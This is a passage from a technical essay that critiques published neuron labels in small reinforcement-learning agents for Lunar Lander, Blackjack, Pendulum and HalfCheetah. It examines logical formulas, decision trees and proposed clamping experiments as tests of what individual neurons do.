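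(θ[−0.15, 0] ∨ θ[0, 0.15]) ∧ ¬LLeg

where θ is the angle of the craft in radians and LLeg is the left leg's contact with the ground. The two angle intervals meet at zero, so this "or" is only a range: the craft is within about 9 degrees of upright and its left leg is up. They took the neuron to be involved in attitude control, which means keeping the craft at the right angle.

Both versions probably study the same network, because they report identical activations for another neuron, neuron 5, before and after the same change of state (4.00 and −4.48). Two separately trained networks would not produce the same numbers. If the network is the same, the neuron's label changed from "attitude control" to "high energy" with no change in its weights.

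The formulas themselves disagree less than those labels do, as a few example states show.

| State | February 2025 formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| Upright and hovering, both legs up | True | True |
| Tilted by 0.3 radians, moving slowly, both legs up | False | True |
| Upright at altitude 0.8, moving left at 0.5 and turning counterclockwise, both legs up | True | False |
| Upright, only the left leg down, moving slowly | False | True |
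| Upright, only the right leg down, moving slowly | True | False |
| At rest on both legs | False | False |

The first and last rows are probably by far the most common situations. The reward falls as the craft tilts, so a trained agent stays close to upright for most of a flight, and one leg usually touches down only shortly before the other. For the remaining rows, the revised formula is the better guide, given its score. It implies that the neuron keeps firing when a slow-moving craft tilts, which would make attitude control a poor description.

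Some of the difference comes from the vocabulary. In the February version, one of the hand-chosen velocity intervals ran from −0.4 to 0.2. In the revised version, no combination of the angle intervals means "within 0.15 of upright". Neither search could have produced the other's formula exactly. The revised search also differs by joining each surviving formula to any atomic concept, not just to other surviving formulas.

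Formulas for image classifiers also depend on their vocabulary, as with the vertical rails. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* that a formula can also miss concepts that people marked at a different level of detail. In their method, the user lists any concepts, a segmentation model finds them in the images, and the user can revise the list after seeing the formulas. This would be much easier with a lander, since a new concept such as "horizontal velocity above −0.34" takes one line of code and no segmentation model.

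The label also depends on which states are sampled. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labeled the neurons of one scene classifier twice with the same method, using a different collection of annotated photographs each time. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239, for instance, was labeled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

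When a neuron received different labels from two collections of photographs, Ramaswamy and colleagues checked how well each label fitted the neuron in the other collection. The score was usually below 0.04, the minimum that the method requires for a label. Most of these neurons therefore seemed polysemantic only because the two collections had produced different labels. Likewise, the two formulas for neuron 41 should not count as evidence that it has two meanings.

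### Does the neuron just signal "in the air"?

Both formulas are true for most of a flight and false most of the time on the ground. A simpler hypothesis is that neuron 41 mainly signals that the craft is in the air, and the other conditions describe exceptions.

The vocabulary allowed the search to return "right leg up" alone, but it returned a longer formula because J doesn't penalize length. The search can add a concept for a gain of only 0.001 in J, so the five concepts in the published formula may contribute very unequally.

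How much the extra concepts contribute depends on how often the exceptions occur. Leaving aside the rare slides to the right, the revised formula is true only when the right leg is up. The score of "right leg up" alone is then roughly

J ≈ (firing rate of neuron 41) ÷ (share of states with the right leg up)

Suppose the right leg is up in 80% of the sampled states. If the neuron fires in 78%, "right leg up" scores about 0.98, and the four extra concepts improve the score by only 0.02. If the neuron fires in only 50%, "right leg up" scores about 0.63, and the exceptions are a large part of the neuron's behavior.

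Judging by the launches, the exceptions seem fairly rare. About three in ten launches begin with a leftward velocity beyond 0.34, and the agent has to slow down before it lands. If those flights move that fast for half their time in the air, and turn counterclockwise for half of that, the exceptions make up about 7% of flight and "right leg up" scores about 0.93. These proportions are guesses, and the agent may also build up leftward speed by itself, for example to return from the right side of the screen.

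Jiang and colleagues report neither the firing rate nor the share of states with the right leg up. They link to a public code repository, but code for training and analysis would not be enough to compute these figures. A newly trained agent would be a different network, and its neuron 41 would have no special connection to this one. Computing the figures would take minutes with the original weights and either the original states or new ones from the same agent.

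We can use neuron 19 to estimate an upper limit on how often neuron 41 fires. Neuron 19 has the formula "left leg down and right leg down", with a J of 0.984, and outputs about 7.9 when the craft stands on both legs. Jiang and colleagues analysed only neurons active in at least 5% of states, so the craft must be on both legs in roughly 5% of states or more. The formula for neuron 41 is false in nearly all of these, so neuron 41 can fire in at most about 95% of states.

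An always-true formula would therefore score at most about 0.95. The published score is 0.999, and part of the improvement must come from detecting when the craft has landed. Neuron 19 fires when the craft has landed and neuron 41 fires mostly when it hasn't, so the two may carry much the same information with opposite signs.

Neuron 19 is also a useful check on the comparison between versions. In February 2025, its formula was "left leg down *or* right leg down". Leg contact is a yes-or-no reading that needs no cuts, so the new intervals cannot explain the switch from "or" to "and". The two formulas differ only when exactly one leg is down. If neuron 19 is active in about 2,000 of the 10,000 states, a J of 0.984 allows only about 32 mismatches, so a few dozen touchdown states could decide which formula fits better. The switch may only reflect a different sample of landings. For most purposes,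 "landed" is a good label for neuron 19, but its formula is weak evidence about what the neuron does when one leg is down.

### The exceptions and the left engine

The reading "in the air" doesn't explain the exceptions, which may not be arbitrary. Neuron 41 is one of the three neurons that contribute most to the Q-value for firing the left engine. In *lunar_lander.py*, firing that engine pushes an upright craft to the left and turns it counterclockwise. The formula is false in flight when the craft is already moving left quickly and turning counterclockwise, which is when another such push would be least useful. It is true on the ground only when the craft is sliding right, where firing the left engine would slow the slide.

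If the neuron raises the left engine's Q-value, as the paper's wording suggests, it may represent something like "still flying, and a push to the left would do no harm". Its conditions would then have a common purpose, though the neuron would have little to do with energy. Y₄ is hard to explain by the engine's effect, because just after launch the formula is true even for a craft that is moving left quickly and turning counterclockwise.

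A weighted sum would account for Y₄ without giving it a purpose of its own. All the conditions work in a consistent direction: more altitude, more rightward velocity, less counterclockwise rotation and no contact on the right all favour activity. Leg contact also seems to shift the limit on velocity. With the leg up, a velocity above −0.34 is always enough. With it down, the craft needs more than 0.48. If we ignore altitude and rotation, a single sum reproduces both limits:

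z = v + 0.34 − 0.82r

Here v is horizontal velocity, r is 1 if the right leg is down and 0 if it is up, and the unit fires when z is above zero. Adding terms for altitude and clockwise rotation could keep the unit active at some velocities below −0.34. The exact numbers mean little, because they come from the thresholds in the vocabulary and the real neuron comes after two layers that can bend its boundary. But a unit that adds up four readings could produce a formula like the published one, as the miniature adding unit did.

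The recorded activations could help decide between these accounts. If neuron 41 only signals flight, its output should stay about the same when a flying craft's horizontal velocity changes. If it computes a sum, its output should fall steadily toward zero as the craft moves left faster. The published evidence rules out "high energy" but cannot distinguish a flight signal from a sum that favours the left engine. Neither account requires the neuron to combine unrelated things.

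### Neuron 9, where the fit is looser

The third lander neuron that Jiang and colleagues describe in detail has the formula

(LLeg ∨ X₁) ∧ ¬Y₄

with a J of 0.840. They call neuron 9 a monitor of the "low-altitude left region", and describe X₁ as the far left. According to their table, X₁ is everything to the left of −0.02. That is 0.2 units from the centre of a pad that extends 2 units to each side, so a craft can be in the "far left" while standing almost in the middle of the pad.

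"Low altitude" is an equally loose description of ¬Y₄. The table puts the cut at 1.37, so ¬Y₄ includes every height up to 97% of the starting altitude. The text puts the cut at 0.91, which is still 65% of the starting altitude.

The left-leg condition, LLeg, is also a problem for the label. Jiang and colleagues write that LLeg extends the neuron's activity to ground contact "in this region", but the formula joins LLeg and X₁ with "or", so a craft standing on its left leg well to the right of the pad also satisfies it. In words, the formula is "left of centre, or left leg down, except near the top of the screen". This looks more like a mixture of unrelated conditions than the label suggests.

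Neuron 9 is much less certain to be such a mixture than neuron 41, because its formula fits less well. In 16 of every 100 states where neuron 9 fires or its formula holds, only one of the two is true. The neuron's real limit on horizontal position may not be at −0.02, and leg contact may shift that limit, as it seems to do for neuron 41. Plotting the mismatches against horizontal position, separately for left leg up and left leg down, would test this. If they cluster just to one side of −0.02, the formula's limit is probably in the wrong place. If many of them are landings to the right of the pad in which the neuron doesn't fire, LLeg is in the formula mainly because this agent usually lands near the centre.

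## Blackjack neurons and lander neuron 5: testing a formula by changing the state

A lander's position and speed can take so many values that nobody can check a neuron on every state. Jiang and colleagues also trained a DQN agent on blackjack, which has few enough states to check them all.

In Gymnasium's *Blackjack*, the player sees the sum of their own cards, the dealer's one visible card (1 to 10, where 1 is an ace), and whether they hold a usable ace. An ace is usable if it can count as 11 without taking the sum over 21. The player can hit (take another card) or stick (stop), and loses immediately if their sum goes over 21. After the player sticks, the dealer draws until reaching 17 or more, and the higher sum wins. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

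The player's sum ranges from 4 to 21 without a usable ace and from 12 to 21 with one. With ten possible dealer cards, that makes (18 + 10) × 10 = 280 states, so most of the 10,000 sampled states are repeats.

The vocabulary has one atomic concept for each sum (P₂₀ means "the sum is 20"), one for each dealer card (D₁₀), and one each for having and not having a usable ace. In February 2025, Jiang and colleagues published formulas for five neurons:

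| Neuron | Formula | J | Weight to stick | Weight to hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | P₁₇ ∨ P₁₈ ∨ P₁₉ ∨ P₂₀ ∨ P₂₁ | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
| 13 | P₆ ∨ P₇ ∨ P₈ ∨ P₉ ∨ P₁₀ | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 17 | D₇ ∨ D₈ ∨ D₉ ∨ D₁₀ | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| 6 | ¬P₉ ∧ ¬P₁₀ ∧ ¬P₁₁ | 0.89 | 0.078 | −0.189 |
| 60 | NoAce ∧ P₂₀ ∨ P₂₁ ∧ D₁₀ | 0.60 | −0.148 | −0.268 |

The last two columns give each neuron's weights in the Q-values for sticking and hitting. Only the difference between the two weights affects the choice. Neuron 13, for example, lowers both Q-values, but it lowers the one for sticking more, so it favours hitting.

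### Long formulas for single ranges

The formulas for neurons 28, 13 and 17 contain eleven "or"s in total, but each formula describes one unbroken range. Neuron 28 responds to sums of 17 or more, neuron 13 to sums from 6 to 10, and neuron 17 to dealer cards from 7 to 10. The vocabulary has no concept for "at least 17", so the search must list each sum.

Listing sums also uses up the five concepts that a formula may contain. Neuron 13's formula has no room for 4 and 5, even if the neuron fires there too. Those two sums are rare, so the formula would still score about 0.90 if the agent always hits on 11 or less and the neuron fired on every sum from 4 to 10. The published score is 0.79, so there are other mismatches, perhaps at sums of 11 or 12 against certain dealer cards. Feeding all 280 states to the network would show where they are.

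Neuron 17's formula is more informative because it has room for a fifth concept. Jiang and colleagues describe the neuron as monitoring the dealer's strong cards, but an ace is also strong. Machielsen (2026), in *Blackjack and Dynamic Programming*, calculated the best action in every state of this game. With 13 to 16 and no usable ace, the player should hit against 7 to 10 or an ace, and stick against 2 to 6. A neuron for strong dealer cards would therefore also need D₁ in its formula. The search could have added D₁ but did not, so unless it missed a better formula, neuron 17 responds to a high number on the card. "Strong card" would have been a more useful concept, but its formula would have looked more like a mixture, because the ace is at the opposite end of the scale from the other strong cards.

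Neuron 6 is easier to describe by when it doesn't fire, which is mostly at 9, 10 and 11. Its formula is true in 250 of the 280 states, and in about 90% of the states that come up in play. With a J of 0.89, the neuron must fire in at least 0.89 × 0.9, or about 80%, of the sampled states. An always-true formula would therefore score at least 0.80, so the published formula scores at most 0.09 higher.

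Neuron 6's silence at sums of 9 to 11 makes sense, though, because it lowers the Q-value for hitting whenever it fires, and hitting is worth most at those three sums. By Machielsen's odds, hitting against a dealer's 9 is worth −0.21 with a sum of 8, −0.05 with 9, 0.12 with 10, 0.16 with 11 and −0.34 with 12.

### One formula with four meanings

Jiang and colleagues print neuron 60's formula without brackets and describe the neuron as handling "strong hands (20-21) without an ace against a dealer's ten". The formula has a different meaning under the usual order of operations, where "and" comes before "or", just as multiplication comes before addition. Adding brackets can change the meaning in two further ways.

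| Brackets | Meaning | States |
|---|---|---|
| (NoAce ∧ P₂₀) ∨ (P₂₁ ∧ D₁₀) | 20 without a usable ace against any card, or any 21 against a ten | 12 |
| NoAce ∧ (P₂₀ ∨ (P₂₁ ∧ D₁₀)) | Without a usable ace: 20 against any card, or 21 against a ten | 11 |
| ((NoAce ∧ P₂₀) ∨ P₂₁) ∧ D₁₀ | Against a ten: 20 without a usable ace, or any 21 | 3 |
| NoAce ∧ (P₂₀ ∨ P₂₁) ∧ D₁₀ | Against a ten, without a usable ace: 20 or 21 | 2 |

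Reading the formula in the usual order gives the first row, and the published description matches the last. In the last row, neuron 60 responds to one kind of hand in one situation. In the first row, the dealer's card matters when the sum is 21 but not when it is 20, which looks much more like two separate triggers. Whether neuron 60 is a candidate for mixing conditions therefore depends on where the brackets go. Even with the right brackets, a J of 0.60 leaves many mismatches, so the formula is a rough guide at best. The neuron's outputs in the 40 states with a sum of 20 or 21 would show which reading is closest.

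### Changing the hand

To test their formulas, Jiang and colleagues changed one reading in a state so that the formula went from true to false. They recorded the neuron's output and the agent's action before and after the change. In all three blackjack tests the player had no usable ace.

| Neuron | Change | Output before and after | Action before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Sum from 20 to 14, dealer shows 9 | 2.04, −1.03 | Stick, hit |
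| 13 | Sum from 6 to 17, dealer shows 9 | 2.04, −6.89 | Hit, stick |
| 17 | Dealer's card from 9 to 5, sum is 15 | 1.07, −0.92 | Hit, stick |

Each neuron switched off as its formula predicted. The outputs also give a rough idea of where the limits are. Neuron 28's output falls by 3.07 over six points and, if it falls steadily, reaches zero at a sum of 16.0. The same calculation for neuron 17 gives a dealer card of 6.9. Both are just below the formulas' lower limits of 17 and 7, as one would expect of neurons that compare a number with a limit. Neuron 13 must be less regular, because a straight line would reach zero at 8.5, but the neuron can't score 0.79 with this formula unless it usually fires at 9 and 10 as well.

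There are only three pairs of states, and each pair goes from inside the range to well outside it. None of them tests a change that should make no difference, such as going from 20 to 18, and they are not a search for states where the neuron fires even though its formula is false.

### Neuron 5 and its untested tilt condition

The lander test concerned neuron 5, which Jiang and colleagues identified from its output weights as a key contributor to firing the left engine. Its February 2025 formula was

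(¬X[−0.25, 0] ∧ ¬θ[−1, −0.15] ∧ (Vx[−0.4, 0.2] ∨ X[0.25, 0.4])) ∨ θ[0.15, 1]

Splitting it into disjuncts gives three ways to make it true:

- **Slow:** horizontal velocity is between −0.4 and 0.2, the craft is not tilted clockwise by more than 0.15, and it is not in the strip just left of the pad's centre.
- **Right:** position is between 0.25 and 0.4, and the craft is not tilted clockwise by more than 0.15.
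- **Tilt:** the craft is tilted counterclockwise by more than 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees.

In the published state, the craft was at x = 0.27 and y = 0.26, with a horizontal velocity of −0.13, a vertical velocity of −0.30, an angle of 0.13, an angular velocity of −0.04 and both legs up. The neuron's output was 4.00 and the agent fired the left engine. Jiang and colleagues then moved the craft to x = −0.24 and kept everything else the same. The output fell to −4.48 and the agent fired the main engine.

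The first state satisfies both "slow" and "right", and the move makes both false at once, so the test can't show whether either condition is enough alone. The test also doesn't cover "tilt", which is false before and after because an angle of 0.13 is just under the limit.

That is unfortunate, since "tilt" is the hardest part to explain. If neuron 5 makes the agent more likely to fire the left engine, which turns the craft counterclockwise, then its activity when the craft already tilts that way would tend to make the tilt worse. The agent may lean counterclockwise to fly left, mostly when it is to the right of the pad. The neuron might then respond only to position, with tilt appearing in the formula because the two usually occur together.

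The published outputs also cast doubt on another part of the formula. "Slow" excludes only the strip from −0.25 to 0, so it becomes true again if the craft moves slightly further left, to x = −0.26. For the neuron to fire there, its output would have to rise from −4.48 to above zero while the craft moves by 0.02, a slope more than 13 times as steep as the average between the two published states. Most likely the neuron stays off and the formula is wrong in this region, which the agent may rarely visit at low speed. If the output changes steadily between the published states, it reaches zero at x = 0.03, so for a craft moving like this one, the neuron may detect only "right of centre".

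Testing each disjunct alone would settle much of this. The states below keep the published altitude, vertical velocity, angular velocity and leg readings.

| True part | Position | Horizontal velocity | Angle | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.13 | True |
| Slow only, far left | −0.35 | −0.13 | 0.13 | True |
| Right only | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.13 | True |
| Tilt only | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.40 | True |
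| None | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.13 | False |

A better test would use several dozen flying states per row instead of one, because the other readings may matter too. The states would come from recorded episodes, with only the necessary readings changed. If the neuron stays off in "tilt only", tilt is probably in the formula because it accompanies something else. If it fires in the last row, the formula leaves out a trigger. If it fires in the first four rows and stays off in the last, each condition is enough on its own to make the neuron fire in those states.

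Even that result would be compatible with a weighted sum. To tell a sum from a true "or", one can compare four outputs, taken before the ReLU:

I = h(right, tilted) − h(right, upright) − h(left, tilted) + h(left, upright)

Here "upright" means the published angle of 0.13. If the neuron computes a sum, tilting the craft adds the same amount wherever the craft is, so I is zero. Suppose tilting the craft on the left raised the output from −4.48 to 2.00, an increase of 6.48. A sum would then give 4.00 + 6.48 = 10.48 for a tilted craft on the right. If the neuron computes an "or", the second condition should add little once the first one holds, so the output would stay much closer to 4 and I would be well below zero.

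### Did the neuron cause the new action?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that their tests support both the formulas and the possibility of controlling the agent through its neurons. The tests give limited support to the formulas. They are weak evidence for control, because changing the state affects every neuron in the network, including all 64 in the last hidden layer when the hand goes from 20 to 14, and any of those 64 might account for the new action.

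The new actions are also what the game requires. According to Machielsen's tables, the best action changes in the same way in all three blackjack tests, so looking up each hand in those tables would be enough to pass the action part of the test, with no neurons involved. The lander test has a similar problem. The left engine pushes the craft towards the pad at x = 0.27 and away from it at x = −0.24, so any competent agent has a reason to stop firing it.

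The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) distinguishes experiments that change the input and measure the neuron from experiments that change the neuron and measure the output. Clamping is an experiment of the second kind that holds the neuron at a chosen value while the state stays the same. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the difference between information a network encodes and information it uses.

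Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's highest-scoring explanations of neurons in GPT-2. The neurons fired on 64% of the test cases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered half of the cases where the neurons fired. They then gave neurons the values they had on other inputs, to see whether the model's answers would change accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations implied.

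### Clamping a blackjack neuron on paper

In the last hidden layer, the effect of clamping is simple arithmetic. The change in an action's Q-value between states s and s′ is a sum over all 64 neurons:

Q(s′, a) − Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wₐᵢ (hᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s))

Here hᵢ is neuron i's output after the ReLU and wₐᵢ is its weight to action a. Changing the state changes all 64 terms, whereas clamping one neuron changes only that neuron's term. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, calls the change in output caused by clamping a neuron its indirect effect.

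For neuron 28 with a sum of 20, the output is 2.044, so it adds (0.371 − 0.157) × 2.044 = 0.44 to sticking's lead over hitting. The network's own Q-values are not published, but we can work out the correct ones. In *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (Song, 2026), the value of sticking is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. With Machielsen's dealer odds, that is 0.82 − 0.06 = 0.76 for 20 against a dealer's 9. Hitting is worth −0.85, since only an ace avoids going over 21. Sticking therefore leads by 1.61. If the network's values are close to these, sticking would still lead by 1.17 with neuron 28 set to zero.

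The same calculation for the other two neurons gives different results.

| Neuron and hand | Correct lead | Neuron's contribution | Lead with the neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, with 20 against 9 | Stick by 1.61 | 0.44 | Stick by 1.17 |
| 13, with 6 against 9 | Hit by 0.25 | 0.94 | Stick by 0.69 |
| 17, with 15 against 9 | Hit by 0.07 | 0.12 | Stick by 0.05 |

Neuron 13 probably does cause the agent to hit on 6. The result for neuron 17 is too close to call. Neuron 28 is almost certainly not needed for sticking on 20, although the published test makes it look decisive. The correct lead changes by 1.72 when the hand changes from 20 to 14, and neuron 28 accounts for only about a quarter of that. It could still change the agent's action on a closer hand. With 14 against a 9, hitting leads by only 0.11, so forcing the neuron to 2.044 would probably make the agent stick.

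These results depend on how well the agent learned the game. Song trained three simpler learners on a fuller casino version, and the best of them chose the correct action in only 46% of decision states after a million hands. Jiang and colleagues' agent learned a much smaller game, but its Q-values could still be quite inaccurate, and reading them directly from the network would remove that doubt.

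### Clamping neuron 5

A clamp test also requires choosing a value to hold the neuron at. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses four: zero, the neuron's average, its value on some other input, and its value on one particular input chosen for comparison. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against zero, because a language model's neurons may never take that value naturally, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. This objection is weaker for ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever they are off. In the lander test, at x = −0.24, neuron 5's value before the ReLU is −4.48, so its output is zero, and setting the output to zero is the same experiment as copying it from that state.

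Neuron 5 can be clamped in two ways. The first leaves the craft at x = 0.27 and sets the neuron to zero. If the agent stops firing the left engine, it needed the neuron in that state. If it keeps firing the left engine, the other neurons are enough to produce that action. The second moves the craft to x = −0.24 but holds the neuron at 4.00. If the agent still switches to the main engine, the switch doesn't depend on neuron 5 turning off. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) calls this remaining effect, with the neuron held fixed, the direct effect. If the agent fires the left engine instead, the neuron's activity is enough to reverse the decision.

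Either experiment needs a control, because changing any strongly connected neuron might disturb the agent. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a good example of such a control in a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. On boards where two cells each had only one possible digit, switching off the neurons for one cell lowered the score of that cell's digit by 11.4 and changed the score of the other cell's digit by only 0.66. For neuron 5, one could clamp other neurons with similarly large outputs and weights, and check that the left engine's Q-value doesn't fall as much.

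Clamping also has to cover many states. *Prism* (2026) did this with a game-playing agent that assigns each position to one of a set of internal concepts and chooses its move based on that concept. Replacing the concept while leaving the position unchanged altered the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, though in some positions the move rarely changed. How often the agent used a concept did not reliably indicate how important it was. Disabling the most common concept, used in 33% of positions, lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points, while disabling one used in 15.4% lowered it by 48.2 points. All of that agent's decisions pass through its concepts, whereas a lander neuron is only one of 64, so clamping it would probably change the action much less often.

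Clamping should be repeated in states where only "slow", only "right" or only "tilt" is true. The neuron's output weights are the same in every state, so at a given output it adds the same four amounts to the four Q-values, whatever made it fire. Its triggers may be unrelated as descriptions of the craft, but they all shift the Q-values towards the same actions. That shift can help in some states and not in others. For example, a shift towards the left engine probably doesn't help a craft that is already tilted counterclockwise. Units in earlier layers, such as the channels that researchers have clamped in agents playing the maze game Heist, can have different effects in different states because later layers process their output.

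## Pendulum and running-robot neurons read with decision trees

Unlike a fitted formula, a decision tree doesn't require people to choose the threshold β or the intervals for each reading in advance. In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate tree to each neuron of several small control networks. They published a revised version as *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2023). One of their neurons responds both when a running robot's foot lands too early and when the robot starts to flip forward, which raises the question of when two conditions count as unrelated.

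### How a tree produces "and" and "or"

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, each about one reading of the state. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds a prediction of the neuron's output. To build the tree, a program records the state and the neuron's output at every time step of many episodes. It tries a question for every reading and cut point, keeps the one that best separates high outputs from low ones, measured by squared error, and repeats the process within each of the two resulting groups. Wang and colleagues allowed at most three questions in a row and required each leaf to hold at least 10% of the recorded time steps.

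The miniature adding unit makes a convenient example. Its output is max(0, y + v − 2), where altitude y and speed v each run from 0 to 3. A tree with two questions in a row first asks whether y is at most 1, then asks about v:

| Path to the leaf | States | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| y at most 1 **and** v at most 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| y at most 1 **and** v = 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| y at least 2 **and** v at most 1 | 4 | 1.0 |
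| y at least 2 **and** v at least 2 | 4 | 3.0 |

Every path from the first question to a leaf is a conjunction, because a state has to satisfy all the answers along it. An "or" appears when separate leaves have similar averages. Although the unit here only adds two numbers, an output between 1 and 1.5 could mean "low and at top speed" or "high and slow", which are nearly opposite situations.

Because the tree predicts the strength of the output, it also gives some evidence of the addition. The last leaf has an output of 3, at least twice that of either middle leaf.

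Jiang and colleagues used the same intervals for every lander neuron, whereas a tree places its cuts where the output of the neuron under study changes, so a neuron that switches on at an unusual speed gets a cut at that speed. But each split still uses only one reading, so the tree can only approximate a weighted sum of readings with a step function. Because of the 10% minimum leaf size, a trigger that occurs in 3% of time steps can never have a leaf of its own.

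Wang and colleagues added a second tree that works in reverse, inferring from the neuron's output which path the state is on, so that someone could monitor the neuron without access to the state. If this tree often confuses two leaves, the neuron gives the same signal in both, which would directly reveal an "or". But they report only an average score, the share of answers on the inferred path that are true of the actual state. For the type of network they favour, it is 0.47 on the pendulum and 0.59 on the running robot. Flipping a coin at every question would score 0.5, so these scores are poor evidence that a single neuron's output is enough to infer the situation.

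### A pendulum neuron with five leaves

A neural circuit policy (NCP) is a small, sparsely connected network. Its neurons follow differential equations, so their outputs depend on recent inputs as well as the current one. Its command neurons, which are partly connected to each other, drive the motor neurons that set the action.

In the pendulum task, the agent applies a limited torque to swing a rod upright and keep it there. Wang and colleagues trained an NCP with four command neurons using PPO. They describe the state by the rod's angle, which is zero when upright and runs from −π to π, and its angular velocity, which is positive when clockwise. The tree for command neuron 3 has five leaves:

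| Angular velocity | Angle | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| At most −0.33 | Any | Turning counterclockwise |
| −0.33 to 0.44 | Any | Nearly still |
| Above 0.44 | At most −1.31 | Turning clockwise, low on one side |
| Above 0.44 | −1.31 to 1.44 | Turning clockwise, in the upper part |
| Above 0.44 | Above 1.44 | Turning clockwise, low on the other side |

They describe the neuron as having fine-grained strategies for situations such as swinging clockwise on the lower left or lower right, and steadying a clockwise turn near the top. But the cuts lie 75 and 83 degrees from upright, so the leaf described as "near the top" covers almost the whole upper half of the circle. It includes both a rod rising towards the top and one already falling away from it, which generally need different torques.

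The two "low" leaves may be a single trigger. Angles of −π and π both mean that the rod hangs straight down, so the two leaves meet at the bottom of the circle and form one unbroken arc. The tree treats the angle as a number on a line, so isolating the upper part takes two cuts and produces two outer pieces, whether or not the neuron distinguishes them. The average outputs of these leaves would show whether it does, but the published rules don't include them.

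### Two neurons in a running robot

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and earns reward for running forward. Its state has 17 numbers, including the height and angle of its body, the angles of its thighs, shins and feet, and how fast each of these is changing. Wang and colleagues examined an NCP with ten command neurons, again trained with PPO, and described two of the neurons in detail.

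Command neuron 7 follows the gait cycle. Its tree splits first on the angle of the back thigh and then, on one branch, on the speed of the front shin. These splits roughly separate stance, when the robot pushes against the ground, from flight, when it is in the air. Further splits divide lift-off and touchdown more finely, giving six leaves. The published rules mark one leaf as a "conflict" because its conditions contradict each other. But the leaf holds at least 10% of the data, so it can't be impossible, and the mistake must lie in the program that simplified the rules. The drawing of the tree shows a second split on the same thigh angle, at about −0.5, so this leaf probably covers the range from −0.5 to −0.27.

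A neuron like this will often give the same output in different situations. If its output rises and falls once per stride, it passes through every middle value twice. A middle value could therefore mean "just after lift-off" or "just before touchdown", even if the neuron doesn't combine unrelated conditions.

Command neuron 3 is the more interesting case. Wang and colleagues report that it peaks in two situations that could destabilize the gait: a foot touching down too early, which they call branch 6A, and a forward flip, branch 6B. They suggest monitoring the neuron to detect failures. Its tree has four leaves:

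| Angular velocity of the front thigh | Second condition |
|---|---|
| At most −6.91 | Height at most −0.08 |
| At most −6.91 | Height above −0.08 |
| Above −6.91 | Front foot angle at most −0.13 |
| Above −6.91 | Front foot angle above −0.13 |

None of these rules uses the angle or rotation of the body, the first thing one would check to detect a flip. The state also has no reading for ground contact. People chose the names "early touchdown" and "forward flip" for two of the leaves after looking at the robot's movements.

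### Is neuron 3 a failure detector?

HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the robot falls, so Wang and colleagues checked their interpretation using the reward for forward movement. They averaged this reward at each of the four time steps after the neuron's output entered a branch's range, and compared these averages with the reward at all other time steps. The last column below adds the mean of these four averages.

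| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After early touchdown (6A) | 5.405 | 5.414 | 6.048 | 6.730 | 5.90 |
| All other steps | 6.235 | 6.233 | 6.031 | 5.813 | 6.08 |
| After forward flip (6B) | 7.145 | 6.431 | 5.392 | 4.998 | 5.99 |
| All other steps | 5.360 | 5.794 | 6.425 | 6.664 | 6.06 |

They take the low reward right after 6A as a sign that the early touchdown brakes the robot. After 6B, the reward starts high and then drops. They attribute this to a flip that first throws the body forward and then leaves it badly placed.

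The same numbers reveal how common the two branches are. The overall average for a given step must be the same whether we combine the first two rows or the last two. If p is the share of time steps in 6A and q the share in 6B, the first two columns give

5.405p + 6.235(1 − p) = 7.145q + 5.360(1 − q)

5.414p + 6.233(1 − p) = 6.431q + 5.794(1 − q)

The solution is p = 0.24 and q = 0.38, which also fits the other two columns. The robot would therefore be tripping or flipping in 62% of time steps while running at nearly its average speed, so these branches are not rare failures. Over four steps, 6A reduces the forward reward by about 3% and 6B by about 1%.

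They are more likely to be ordinary stages of the stride. One is slow and then speeds up, and the other is fast and then slows down, as expected at opposite points of a cycle. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) grouped similar states of another HalfCheetah agent and followed the order in which the groups occurred. They found two common cycles, one with six phases and one with ten. Their follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), reports that each phase lasts about one time step. Four steps would then be less than one stride, too short to separate a stumble from the normal rhythm. Their agent was trained differently and ran faster, so the NCP's stride may differ in length.

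This changes what counts as a common cause for neuron 3. "Foot down too early" and "body flipping forward" describe different events, but both threaten the gait, so someone who had thought of "threat to the gait" would call the neuron's triggers related. The stride offers another common cause, unrelated to danger. Neither threat to the gait nor the stride is among the 17 readings, so a tree could only list cases of each.

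To test whether neuron 3 signals danger or follows the stride, one could compare moments at the same stage of the stride, some followed by a stumble and some not. The neuron's output should differ between the two groups only if it signals danger. Forward progress should be measured over several complete strides, so that the rhythm averages out. The value function that PPO trains alongside the policy offers another check, since a real threat should lower its estimate of future reward.

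A stronger test would expose the robot to other dangers, such as a backward push or a slipping back foot, that don't involve an early front touchdown or a forward flip. If the neuron responded to those too, that would favour the "threat to the gait" interpretation. If it responded only to the original two dangers, and did so at every stage of the stride, the case for unrelated triggers would be stronger, though the two might still share some other cause.

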